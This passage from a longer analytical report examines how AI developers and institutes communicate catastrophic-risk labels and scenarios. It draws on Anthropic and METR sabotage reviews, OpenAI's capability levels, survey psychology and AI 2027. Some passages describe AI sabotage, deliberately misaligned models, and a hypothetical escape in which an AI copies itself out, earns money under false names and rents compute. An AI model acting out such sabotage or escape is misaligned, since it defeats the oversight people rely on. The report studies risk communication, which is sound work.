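Readers may also misunderstand which event the label describes. Anthropic's February report focuses mainly on sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 4 per cent without sabotage and 6 per cent with it. If the chance of the sabotage is 1 per cent, it adds 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. One reader could take "very low" to describe the 1 per cent and another the 0.02, a fiftyfold difference, even if they agree on all the estimates.

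The definition of the danger also changed. In February it included models that make "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. In April Anthropic excluded honest mistakes but explicitly included harm that a model causes as a side effect of misbehaving. It also replaced "catastrophic" outcomes with "significantly harmful" ones. There were good reasons to tidy up the definition, but "higher than for previous models" now compared two slightly different things. An author who revises a definition should also apply the new one to the old case, so that readers can see how much of the change is due to the revision.

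By August, Anthropic had a formal definition of risk, which thezvi summarises as the total expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards. The label now combines severity with likelihood, so a "low" risk could be a small chance of an enormous disaster or a larger chance of a smaller one.

### What changed in August?

In August Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment as a series of numbered claims. According to thezvi, it concluded that the claims support a rating of "very low" for the risks they cover, but chose "low" out of caution because it had become more uncertain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. It also quotes Anthropic as being less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements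 in the models' capabilities.

Uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to raise an estimate. Suppose an analyst estimates the chance of disaster at 0.01 per cent, based on an argument she is 90 per cent sure is sound. If the argument is unsound, she thinks the chance is 5 per cent. Her overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 5, or about 0.51 per cent, which is about fifty times her original figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. An estimate close to zero can rise much further than it can fall, so new doubts about the supporting argument will usually raise it.

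Someone deciding whether to release a model may need only the combined figure. But when the label rises from "very low" to "low", a reader can't tell whether the models have become more dangerous or Anthropic has become less sure that they are safe. The first problem calls for stronger safeguards and the second for better tests. If the label returns to "very low" next year, the reader won't know whether anything has become safer.

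The IPCC avoids this by rating confidence separately from likelihood. Anthropic did something similar in February when it labelled novel chemical and biological weapons "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August it could have written "very low if our argument holds, but we are less sure of the argument than before". A newspaper would probably have shortened such a long label, but readers of the full version would have learned that Anthropic had become less sure of its argument.

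Anthropic may also have chosen "low" for another reason. One of its claims is about models that somebody has deliberately made misaligned, and it rates that risk as low. thezvi points out that the overall rating then can't be any lower, whatever Anthropic thinks of the rest. He agrees with "low" anyway, because he would want to allow for errors in the argument even if he accepted every step. So at least two reasons lead to the label, and a reader can't tell from it which of them Anthropic would have to remove before it could change the label back.

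Anthropic called the risk from Mythos 5 "very low" in June and "low" in August. It reports that the change is due in large part to uncertainty. That is probably right, but comparing the two labels can't prove it, because the August rating also covers Model 2, which is somewhat more capable, and Anthropic reorganised its whole argument between the two ratings.

### A conclusion without enough support

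METR's reviews show that a label can be right even when the published case for it is poor. Of the four labels in the February risk report, only the one for automated research was "very low" with no caveat. METR (2026) reviewed that section and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the label.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that their framing could have influenced the answers. METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give accurate answers in surveys like this one. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey.

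METR writes that it would probably have disagreed with "very low" if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed in the end because of what it had learned since the model's release. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research by itself in the most important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one of those fields.

In a separate review of the sabotage report on the same model, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it considered several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

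In both cases, some of the best evidence for the label arrived after the release. That evidence is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but it can't help anyone decide whether to release the next model. A reader who sees only "very low" also can't tell that a careful reviewer found the argument for it inadequate. Printing an evidence grade next to the label, such as "very low; published evidence weak", would fix this.

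It is also unclear how much METR's agreement with the label "very low" proves, because METR and Anthropic may have different probabilities in mind. If Anthropic had written "below 0.1 per cent" and METR had accepted it, the two would have agreed on a definite claim. METR's agreement does show that it saw no reason for alarm, but it can't be treated as a second estimate of the same probability.

### "Cannot rule out"

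OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), by contrast, uses labels to sort models by what they can do. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, for example, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and a Critical model also requires them during development.

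OpenAI will apply a level to a model without proof that the model has reached it. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use software on a person's behalf, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Axios reported that in August OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level, according to its *Path to Astra*.

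"Cannot rule out" normally commits an author to very little, since hardly anyone can rule out an escape or a planet-cooling AI. When the IPCC writes that a sea-level rise of nearly 2 m "cannot be ruled out", it leaves readers to decide how to respond. Under OpenAI's version, the company has to add safeguards if testers cannot rule out the ability, and accept the delay and expense. That gives it a reason to run better tests, but also to convince itself that its existing tests are good enough.

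Anthropic has used a similar rule. Its policy once required a detailed case about misalignment for any model that passed a certain threshold in AI research. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not passed it, but found that ruling this out had become harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. For this reason, it had already committed to writing a sabotage report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The resulting report contained the label "very low but not negligible".

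Precautionary labels become less informative as tests become too easy for new models. Suppose a test can separate weak models from strong ones, but every new model now gets full marks. Testers can't rule out the dangerous ability in any of them, so they label them all High, including some that don't have it. A reader can still learn from the label which safeguards the company must apply, but not which model is more capable.

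The two companies' labels also aren't comparable, because they measure different things. OpenAI's "High" describes a model's ability, whether or not the safeguards work, while Anthropic's "very low" describes the harm that remains after safeguards. A model with dangerous abilities and effective safeguards could deserve both labels. Somebody who reads that one company's model is "Critical" and another's risk is "low" might conclude, without good reason, that the first is far more dangerous.

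### What European rules accept

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, which is roughly a large-scale risk from the most capable models.

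The Code accepts quantitative, semi-quantitative and qualitative estimates. Its examples include a single score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and ranges of percentages and of damage in euros. A developer that writes "very low" is therefore using an acceptable format, but it still has to show how it arrived at the estimate.

The Code doesn't define "unlikely" or "moderate", so two companies can use the same word for very different risks. Its first example also lets a developer combine probability and severity in one word, which is the same problem as with "low" in August. The matrix keeps the two separate, but it has the weaknesses that Cox found in matrices generally.

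The Code is stricter in another way, because signatories must decide in advance which risks they will accept. They do this with tiers they define by measurable features of a model, above all its capabilities. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty and for the limits of their tests. A safety margin is a neater way to be cautious than changing the label, because the developer keeps its best estimate of the risk and sets a stricter limit. An engineer does the same when she records the load she expects and builds a bridge that can carry several times as much. In August Anthropic put the margin into the estimate, where readers can't see how large it is.

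### How readers take the words

If developers don't define their words, readers will supply their own meanings. Psychologists have studied how people do this even with terms the IPCC has defined. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 per cent, "unlikely" for at most 33 per cent, and "very unlikely" for at most 10 per cent.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave volunteers sentences containing probability words from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the writers had in mind. Some volunteers could look up the words' definitions in a table, as readers of the real report can. Others saw each word's numerical range printed next to it.

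The volunteers took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than the IPCC intends and "very unlikely" to mean a much higher one, even when they had access to the table. Their estimates also varied widely from person to person, partly depending on what they already believed about climate change. Their answers were closer to the official meanings when the numbers appeared beside the words.

Budescu and co-authors then repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Readers everywhere again took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Printing the range beside the word again brought their answers closer to the IPCC's meaning, and also helped them tell the terms apart. This consistency is notable because translation might have changed how readers understood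 a word like "unlikely".

Some of this pull towards the middle is unavoidable. If the correct answer is 2 per cent, a careless reader can overestimate it by 98 points but underestimate it by only 2, so the average answer will be too high even if most people understand the term. A high average therefore doesn't show that a typical reader of "very low" imagines something like 30 per cent. A few readers probably do, though, and an author who wants to reassure the public has to think about them too.

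Printing a probability range was the remedy that worked in these experiments. To do that, Anthropic would first have to decide what range it means by the label, and an author who has no probability to give can't use this remedy.

The severity of an event also affects how people read the label. In *Communicating environmental risks*, Harris and Corner (2011) ran three experiments that varied how bad an event was but kept its underlying frequency the same. People took the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event was severe than when it was neutral. They suggest that people lean towards the higher figure because underestimating the chance of a disaster is usually worse than overestimating it.

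They fixed the frequency because readers also adjust for how common they think an event is. Weber and Hilton showed this in 1990 for medical forecasts. A "slight chance" of a headache suggests a larger number than a "slight chance" of a brain tumour, since headaches are much more common. With AI catastrophes, the severity should make "very low" sound like a larger probability, but the fact that no such catastrophe has ever happened should make it sound like a smaller one. Nobody can tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger.

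The caveat in "very low but not negligible" could matter as well. *The directionality of verbal probability expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999) found that people were much more willing to recommend a treatment with "some possibility" of helping than one whose benefit was "quite uncertain", even though they took the two phrases to mean similar probabilities. The first phrase directs attention to success and the second to failure. Similarly, "very low" directs attention to the catastrophe not happening and "not negligible" to its happening. By dropping "but not negligible" in April, Anthropic may have made the risk sound smaller to some readers, although the comparison with earlier models that replaced it probably made the risk sound larger to others.

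### What "can" happen

Writers describing remote scenarios often avoid likelihood terms and say that something "can" or "could" happen, which claims only that the event is possible. Teigen and Filkuková (2013) tested the word "can" in *Can > Will*. People who knew how often various outcomes occurred tended to name the most extreme one when asked what "can" happen, although it was rare. But people who were told that something "can" happen thought it fairly probable.

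Suppose most batteries of a certain model last five hours, and one in fifty lasts eight. The manufacturer will advertise that the battery "can" last eight hours. This is true of the longest-lasting batteries, but many customers will read it as a forecast and expect about eight hours from theirs.

The same could easily happen with scenario B, the pandemic. If the fictional institute writes that an engineered pandemic "can kill a hundred million people", it has probably picked that figure because it is near the worst it considers possible. Readers may take it for a typical result. The institute would do better to write that most of the outbreaks it can imagine would kill far fewer, and that a hundred million is close to the worst case. Readers would then know that the figure is extreme, and the institute would not have to say how likely any outbreak is.

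No published experiment seems to have tested how people read "very low", "low" or "Critical" in an AI developer's report. The nearest substitutes are studies of climate terms, but their readers were judging statements by scientists from many countries about the natural world, whereas Anthropic is rating its own products. Readers who distrust the company might take "very low" to mean a higher risk than if a scientist had used the same words.

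For the experiment, researchers would only need to show people the same summary of a model, with the risk labelled "very low", "low" or "low, but with substantial uncertainty", and ask what probability they think the company has in mind, how sure they think the company is, and what they think the government should do. If people gave the same answers for "low" and "very low", the public would have learned almost nothing from Anthropic's change of label in August. Safety researchers and officials should also take part, since they are the most likely to act on such a label.

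### Would standard terms help?

Some AI safety researchers propose borrowing the IPCC's terms. Climate scientists have used and refined them for decades in a publicly contested field, and readers could trust that a word meant the same thing in two different reports. The usual suggestion is to write the range in the sentence, as in "unlikely (10–20 per cent)", which the experiments also favour. Anthropic and METR could then check whether they actually agree on the level of risk.

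The IPCC's scale is too coarse at the bottom, though. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1 per cent. That range includes both the 0.12 per cent that the median sceptic gave for an existential catastrophe from AI and titotal's extrapolated chance of 3 in a billion that terrorists will wipe out humanity, which is 400,000 times smaller. Most remote scenarios would get the same label. A scale for AI would need several more terms below 1 per cent, but people find it very hard to tell such small probabilities apart, as the survey of college graduates showed.

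A more basic difficulty is that these terms stand for ranges of probability. They suit an author who has an estimate but prefers not to state it. An author who finds 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent about equally defensible can't honestly choose between "exceptionally unlikely" and "very unlikely".

Such an author can define her categories by what people have observed. Anthropic began to do this in February with its two examples, and OpenAI does it with capabilities. For scenario D, the escape, the institute's categories might look like this.

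| Category | What observers have found |
|---|---|
| No sign of the ability | In thorough tests, no AI system has managed to copy itself to outside computers and keep running there |
| Disputed | Fair tests have given conflicting results |
| Ability shown, control holds | Some systems can do it, but their developers have stopped every realistic attempt |
| Control has failed | A system has kept running outside its developer's control for some time |

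The scenario belongs in the second row, based on the evidence that Uuk and colleagues reviewed, which ends in August 2025. Readers can dispute this placement by citing a test, which they couldn't do with "very low". They also know what kind of event would move the scenario down the table, and anyone who changes its category in a later edition will have to cite something that happened.

The table still involves judgement. Somebody has to decide what counts as a thorough test or a realistic attempt, and a developer could make "every" true by testing rarely. The institute also orders the rows by what it takes to be increasing danger, so readers will draw conclusions about likelihood from them. That is reasonable, because an escape is surely more likely once a system has the ability. But the institute shouldn't rename the rows "very low", "low", "medium" and "high". Those words would suggest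 that it had estimated the chance of an escape, when it has only recorded test results.

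## Do disclaimers stop readers from treating a scenario as a forecast?

Whatever the fictional institute calls scenario D, it still has to describe an AI system escaping, and readers can easily take a story about the future for a prediction. Authors usually try to prevent this with a disclaimer. Four kinds are common, and each addresses a different mistake.

| Disclaimer | Mistake it should prevent | Mistake readers can still make |
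|---|---|---|
| "This is not a forecast" | Thinking that the author predicts these events | Thinking that the author must consider them unlikely |
| "This is not our central expectation" | Thinking that the author considers this the likeliest future | Thinking that it comes a close second |
| "No probability is implied" | Reading a likelihood into the order, length or number of the scenarios | Thinking that the author has no opinion about likelihood at all |
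| "This list is not exhaustive" | Thinking that anything missing from the list can't happen | Thinking that whatever is missing must be minor |

Suppose an institute publishes four scenarios, one of them a pandemic, and its only disclaimer is "This is not a forecast". A reader will know that the institute isn't predicting a pandemic, but may still give each scenario a 25 per cent chance.

The disclaimer "We give no numerical probability" would be accurate in the institute's report, but "No probability is implied" would be untrue because "remote" already implies a low one.

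### The wording of bank stress tests

Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession and uses the results to help decide how much capital they must hold. In the severe scenario in its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), share prices fall by about 58 per cent and house prices by 30 per cent, while unemployment rises from 4.5 to 10 per cent. In its announcement, the Federal Reserve (2026) says that the scenarios are "not forecasts and should not be interpreted as predictions". The full document repeats the point four times in its first eight numbered pages.

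The Federal Reserve also publishes a baseline scenario, in which unemployment never rises above 4.6 per cent. It resembles the average projections of private economists, yet the Federal Reserve says that it isn't a forecast either. Because the same disclaimer accompanies both a financial collapse and a future much like the one economists expect, readers can't infer from it that a scenario is unlikely. The Federal Reserve probably uses the disclaimer for both because it sets interest rates, and investors would search any genuine forecast for clues about its next decision.

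The disclaimer from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, also states what the severe scenario is for. Quoted in Reg Report's *Agencies release stress test scenarios with 28 variables for ’26* (2026), it calls the scenario "a hypothetical scenario designed to assess the strength and resilience of financial institutions". A bank can run that test without believing the recession will happen. Someone reading about an escaped AI system usually has no calculation to do, and may wonder instead whether the escape will happen. The institute could also give its readers a task, for example by asking hospital managers how long they could keep working without power in scenario A.

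### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Imagining an event can make people expect it more, even when they know they are only imagining it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated a Carter victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Carroll attributes this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind.

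The effect was less consistent in his second experiment, in which 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

Explaining an event can have the same effect. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an experiment by Ross and co-authors (1977) in which people read case histories of psychiatric patients, then explained in writing why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but afterwards they thought the patient more likely to do whatever they had explained.

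Hirt and Markman's third experiment comes closer to testing a disclaimer. During the 1993 baseball season, they paid 115 fans to read about the seven teams in one division. They then asked some of the fans to imagine that the Montreal Expos had finished first and to explain how it happened. In the instructions, they told these fans that nobody yet knew which team would win. These fans still gave the Expos a 69 per cent chance on average, compared with 46 per cent among fans who had explained nothing.

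The experiment shows only that a clear statement of ignorance didn't remove the effect. Every fan who explained an Expos victory saw the reminder, and their estimates might have been even higher without it. Hirt and Markman also cite a 1984 study by Lord and co-authors, in which warning people about bias and telling them to "be unbiased" didn't help, but making them consider the opposite conclusion did.

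Writing an explanation takes much more effort than reading a report, but the effect may not depend on that effort. Carroll's students who also explained the imaginary victory were no more affected than those who only imagined it. Knowledge of the subject may offer some protection. Among the fans who explained only an Expos victory, those who knew more about baseball gave the Expos a lower chance of winning.

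It is harder to apply this result to a remote scenario, since 46 per cent is far from remote. The fans' odds rose from about 0.85 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1, a factor of 2.6. If a story about an AI catastrophe raised a reader's odds by the same factor, someone who started at 1 per cent would end up at about 2.5 per cent and would still think the catastrophe very unlikely. Nobody knows whether the effect is larger or smaller for events that people consider remote.

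### The trouble with detail

A story also becomes more convincing as its author adds details, although each detail makes it less likely to come true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated this with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

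The invasion gives a reason for the break, which makes the longer story easier to believe. Scenario D will also become easier to believe if the institute adds that the escaped system earns money by writing software under false names and rents computers in three countries, because each detail helps explain how an escape could work. But even if each step in a ten-step story has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰).

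An author who lists only scenarios with a causal path to the harm needs details to show that each scenario is plausible, but those details may also persuade readers that it is probable. She can reduce this problem by stating the general claim first ("an AI system might escape and stay out of control") and then introducing the story as one of many ways that could happen. Readers may then notice that the story must be less likely than the claim.

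### Does a second story help?

Hirt and Markman had some of their baseball fans explain a first-place finish by the Expos, and then explain how another team could have finished first instead. The Florida Marlins were a brand-new team that hardly anyone took seriously.

| What the fans explained | Average chance they gave the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos victory | 69% |
| An Expos victory, then a St. Louis Cardinals victory | 45% |
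| An Expos victory, then a Chicago Cubs victory | 51% |
| An Expos victory, then a victory by a team of their own choice | 45% |
| An Expos victory, then a Florida Marlins victory | 64% |

Explaining a believable alternative removed most or all of the effect, while explaining an unbelievable one barely changed it. The fans who explained a believable alternative also ranked the Philadelphia Phillies, who went on to win the division, higher than those who explained only an Expos victory, though few of them had explained a Phillies victory. Hirt and Markman conclude that explaining a plausible alternative leads people to consider others on their own.

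This supports publishing several contrasting scenarios instead of one. But Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a less encouraging result. Tetlock asked experts to work through detailed scenarios for the future of particular countries. They raised their probabilities for so many of the scenarios that their figures for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. The experts who drew on many different ideas, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

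Both results could be right, because a second story may correct people's exaggerated belief in the first while they also overestimate the probability of the second. Hirt and Markman asked only for the Expos' chances, so nobody can check whether the fans' probabilities for all seven teams would have added up to 100%.

The institute's four scenarios are also all disasters. Considering the pandemic might make a reader less fixated on the escape, but four vivid disasters could still lead her to overestimate the chance that at least one of them happens. The institute should add a scenario in which AI spreads and no catastrophe follows. This is already its central expectation, but it probably describes that future in a dry paragraph and tells stories only about the disasters. It should write the ordinary future in as much detail as the others and make it believable. A story in which every company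 and government suddenly behaves perfectly would be too implausible to correct the reader's estimate.

### Do readers remember the warning?

Readers who accept a disclaimer may later forget it and remember only the scenario. A related phenomenon is what psychologists call the sleeper effect, in which a message that came with a reason to doubt it becomes more persuasive over time. Researchers first noticed it during the Second World War, when an army propaganda film seemed to have influenced soldiers more after nine weeks than after five days.

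*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. On average, messages that came with a reason to trust them, such as a credible source, lost 0.21 standard deviations of their influence between the first measurement and a later one, while messages that came with a reason for doubt gained 0.08. But people who had seen no message also moved by 0.08 in the same direction, so the doubted messages kept their influence but did not really become more persuasive.

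Results vary widely around the overall average. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) wrote in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* that the sleeper effect had been "notoriously difficult" to produce, except in two studies that Gruder and co-authors published in 1978. Even those two had uneven results. Kumkale and Albarracín calculate that, in the first, persuasion rose by 0.44 standard deviations for a message about a four-day working week and not at all for one about traffic rules.

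In their second study, Gruder and co-authors followed the message with a note that its conclusion was false, a statement meant to make readers resist it, or both. By the later measurement, no more than 6 per cent of any group could recall or recognise what had followed the message. A disclaimer at the end of a long AI scenario might be as easy to forget.

The comparison with scenario disclaimers has limits, though. In 71 per cent of the data sets, the reason for doubt was an untrustworthy source, whereas the institute's readers presumably trust it. Only 15 per cent used a disclaimer about the message, and those disclaimers were much stronger than "this is not a forecast". A note that a conclusion is false contradicts the message, but the institute maintains that scenario D could happen. If a mild disclaimer doesn't reduce belief to begin with, there is also no reduction that could wear off.

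Kumkale and Albarracín found a stronger sleeper effect when the reason for doubt came after the message, and when people had the ability or motivation to think about the message carefully. Many readers of long reports on AI risk have that ability or motivation. A disclaimer should therefore come before the scenario, where it can affect how people read it.

The writer should also repeat the disclaimer wherever people are likely to use the scenario later, such as in a summary for officials. In a 1953 experiment, Kelman and Hovland gave people a message from an untrustworthy source and measured their opinions twice. People who were reminded of the source just before the second measurement had become slightly less persuaded, while those who weren't reminded had become slightly more persuaded. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment only weakly supports repeating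 the disclaimer.

### What happened to *AI 2027*

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a disclaimer changes how people read a story about AI. The closest work studies the effects of the stories themselves. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks, but not less concerned about harms that AI already causes. The reception of a famous scenario offers some further evidence, though from a single case.

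Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, in dated instalments, how AI companies automate their own research and soon build superhuman AI. The story then splits into two endings, one where the companies keep racing and AI eventually kills nearly everyone, and another where they slow down and people stay in control.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented AI 2027 as their best guess at what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. They said they were aiming for accuracy, and they did not say that the scenario wasn't a forecast, so the New York Times was fair to headline its article "This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead". Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer in May 2025 that he had read the scenario.

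Readers did misunderstand the date in AI 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for superhuman AI to arrive, but their median estimates were later. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, with the other 45 per cent spread thinly over later years and "never". Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives a 70 per cent chance that superhuman AI will not exist by the end of that year, and her median falls in 2029. If she puts 2027 in her report's title, people who know only the title will probably think she expects superhuman AI by then.

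In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note to its website explaining that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year, not their median. By then, many people had known the title for months. When Kokotajlo pushed back his estimates of when AI would reach certain abilities, the Guardian reported in January 2026 that he had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. That destruction was one of the scenario's two endings, but the headline presented it as an event with an expected date.

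The second ending of AI 2027 could not have corrected the mistake about the date, because both endings share the same story until after AI has automated most of the research. It may also have done little to counter the first ending. AI 2027 based the racing ending on what seemed most plausible, and the slower one on how people could keep control from the same starting point. If readers also find the slower ending less believable, Hirt and Markman's results suggest that it will do little to weaken their belief in the catastrophe. AI 2027 also invited other people to write competing scenarios, which might work better, provided that the same readers see them.

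The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the vivid storytelling in AI 2027 made the scenario more convincing than its arguments justified. The blogger titotal examined the mathematical model behind the scenario's dates and objected to a curve for AI progress that reaches infinity within a few years, almost regardless of where it starts. The authors accepted some of his criticisms, and in December 2025 they published a new model with later dates.

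### Can a concrete story be checked?

titotal's criticism also supports the best argument for writing such scenarios. He could find the faulty curve because the authors had committed themselves to dates and published their reasoning. If they had written only that AI might soon become dangerous, he would have had nothing to calculate. A detailed story forces its authors to decide what happens first, who notices and why nobody stops it, and a critic can dispute each of those decisions.

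In early 2026, the scenario's writers also graded its predictions for 2025. They found that measurable progress had been slower than in the scenario, though most of its descriptions of events had held up reasonably well. This check provides accountability only for the early chapters. Accurately describing the AI products of 2025 is weak evidence about whether a superhuman system would turn on people, just as good short-run forecasts in the XPT revealed little about who was right on extinction.

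A remote scenario is harder to grade. The institute expected that no AI system would escape within ten years, so if none does, that is little evidence about whether scenario D belonged on the list. Readers can still check the scenario's early steps, such as AI systems learning to copy themselves or to earn money online. But the institute may expect some of those steps to happen even without an escape. The text should say which ones, because otherwise people who remember the story may take every new AI system that earns money as a sign that the catastrophe has begun.

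## Can anyone act on a scenario that has no probability?

A minister who reads about the fictional institute's scenario A, the attack on power grids, has to decide whether to buy spare equipment. Putting off the decision is also a choice, since it leaves the grids as they are. Critics therefore argue that leaving out the probability achieves nothing, because whatever she does will imply one.

### The probability in every choice

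Suppose a precaution costs £10 million and reduces the loss from a catastrophe from £1,000 million to £200 million. If the probability of the catastrophe is p, the precaution saves £800p million on average, so it is worth buying if p is more than 10/800, or 1.25 per cent. A minister who wants the lowest expected cost is therefore acting as if the probability were above 1.25 per cent if she buys the precaution, and below it if she refuses.

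The critics are right about this, but her choice shows only whether she puts the probability above or below 1.25 per cent, which is much easier to judge than the probability itself. Suppose the author finds 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent about equally defensible. A precaution that costs 0.5 breaks even at a probability of 0.0625 per cent, so it is worth taking anywhere in her range. One that costs 100 breaks even at 12.5 per cent, which is above her range, so it is not worth taking. She can give firm advice on any precaution with the same effect unless it costs between 0.8 and 80.

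The institute could therefore publish the threshold instead of a probability, and say that the equipment is worth buying for anyone who thinks the chance of the attack is above 1.25 per cent. Thresholds can also expose inconsistency. Suppose two precautions against the same attack break even at 2 per cent and 0.5 per cent. A government that pays for the first but refuses the second should explain why.

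Calculating a threshold requires knowing how much the precaution would reduce the loss. Engineers can estimate this for spare transformers, but nobody can for most measures against scenario D, the escape. The probability also has to be the chance of catastrophe without the precaution. A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that if people were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but giving up deflection for that reason would be absurd. The commenter doubts that anyone can define the case without precautions for AI, because companies make their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product.

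A threshold is also little help when the loss is enormous. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of a million instead of 1,000, and the precaution still prevents 80 per cent of it, the threshold falls to 0.00125 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some people treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss, because it would also prevent all future lives. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational, because the stakes are infinite. By that reasoning, any precaution that had some effect against the planet-cooling AI would be worth taking.

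### Planning for the worst

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Under minimax loss, the minister finds the largest loss each option could lead to and chooses the option whose largest loss is smallest. Under minimax regret, she does the same with regret, which is the difference between an option's loss in a particular future and the loss from the best available option in that future. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes regret as the view of people in the future who compare a past choice with the one that perfect foresight would have produced.

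| Option | Cost if the catastrophe happens | Cost if it doesn't | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution costing 10 | 210 | 10 | 210 | 10 |
| No precaution | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 790 |
| | | | | |
| Precaution costing 700 | 900 | 700 | 900 | 700 |
| No precaution | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

If the precaution costs 10, the minister buys it under both rules. If it costs 700, she still buys it under minimax loss, because her worst loss is 900 with it and 1,000 without it. Under minimax regret she refuses, because she could regret buying it by 700 but refusing it by only 100. At that price, minimax loss therefore leads her to buy a precaution that is worth the money only if the probability of catastrophe is above 700/800, or 87.5 per cent.

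Both rules still imply a probability. In this example, minimax loss always leads to the same choice as assuming that the catastrophe is certain. Minimax regret leads to the same choice as assuming a 50 per cent chance, since both favour the precaution at any cost below 400. These are strange assumptions about a scenario that its author calls remote. If the chance were one in a million, the minister would still buy the precaution under either rule, paying 10 to save 0.0008 on average.

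The statistician L. J. Savage, who set out the minimax regret rule, also described its faults, and Lempert and colleagues list several of them. The rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters. In a group, one person's fear can count as much as a fear that everyone shares. The rule also often fails to produce a simple ranking. If someone finds a precaution that costs 50 and works as well as the one costing 700, the minister should buy the cheaper one. But the largest regret is now 750 for no precaution and 700 for the expensive one, so the expensive one moves ahead of no precaution, although neither option has changed.

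Savage recommended the rule when people are vague about the probabilities and agree that some option's largest loss is acceptably small. The precaution costing 10 meets this condition if the minister can afford to waste 10. She can then buy it without settling the probability, though she still has to decide how many such precautions she can afford.

### Policies that work in many futures

Lempert and colleagues also use regret, but they try to keep a single extreme future from determining the choice of policy. In their method, robust decision making, analysts look for a policy that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures.

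The analysts start by listing the available actions, the uncertainties that nobody controls, how different people would measure success, and how these might all be related. A computer then generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each pairing one future with one policy, and calculates the policy's regret in that future. When a policy looks promising, the analysts use the computer to search for futures in which it fails, then revise the policy and search again.

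Robust policies usually change as new information arrives. Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. They found that no fixed strategy was robust and preferred one with a safety valve. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) explains that, for climate change, a safety valve ensures that countries reduce emissions without the cost getting too high.

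Analysts can still use probabilities near the end of an analysis, when only a few uncertainties matter. Lempert and colleagues advise them to ask how much the assumed probabilities would have to change to alter the conclusion, which is the same break-even calculation applied to a more complicated decision.

Nobody has a computer model that could do this reliably for the institute's four scenarios, but the institute can work through a few policies by hand.

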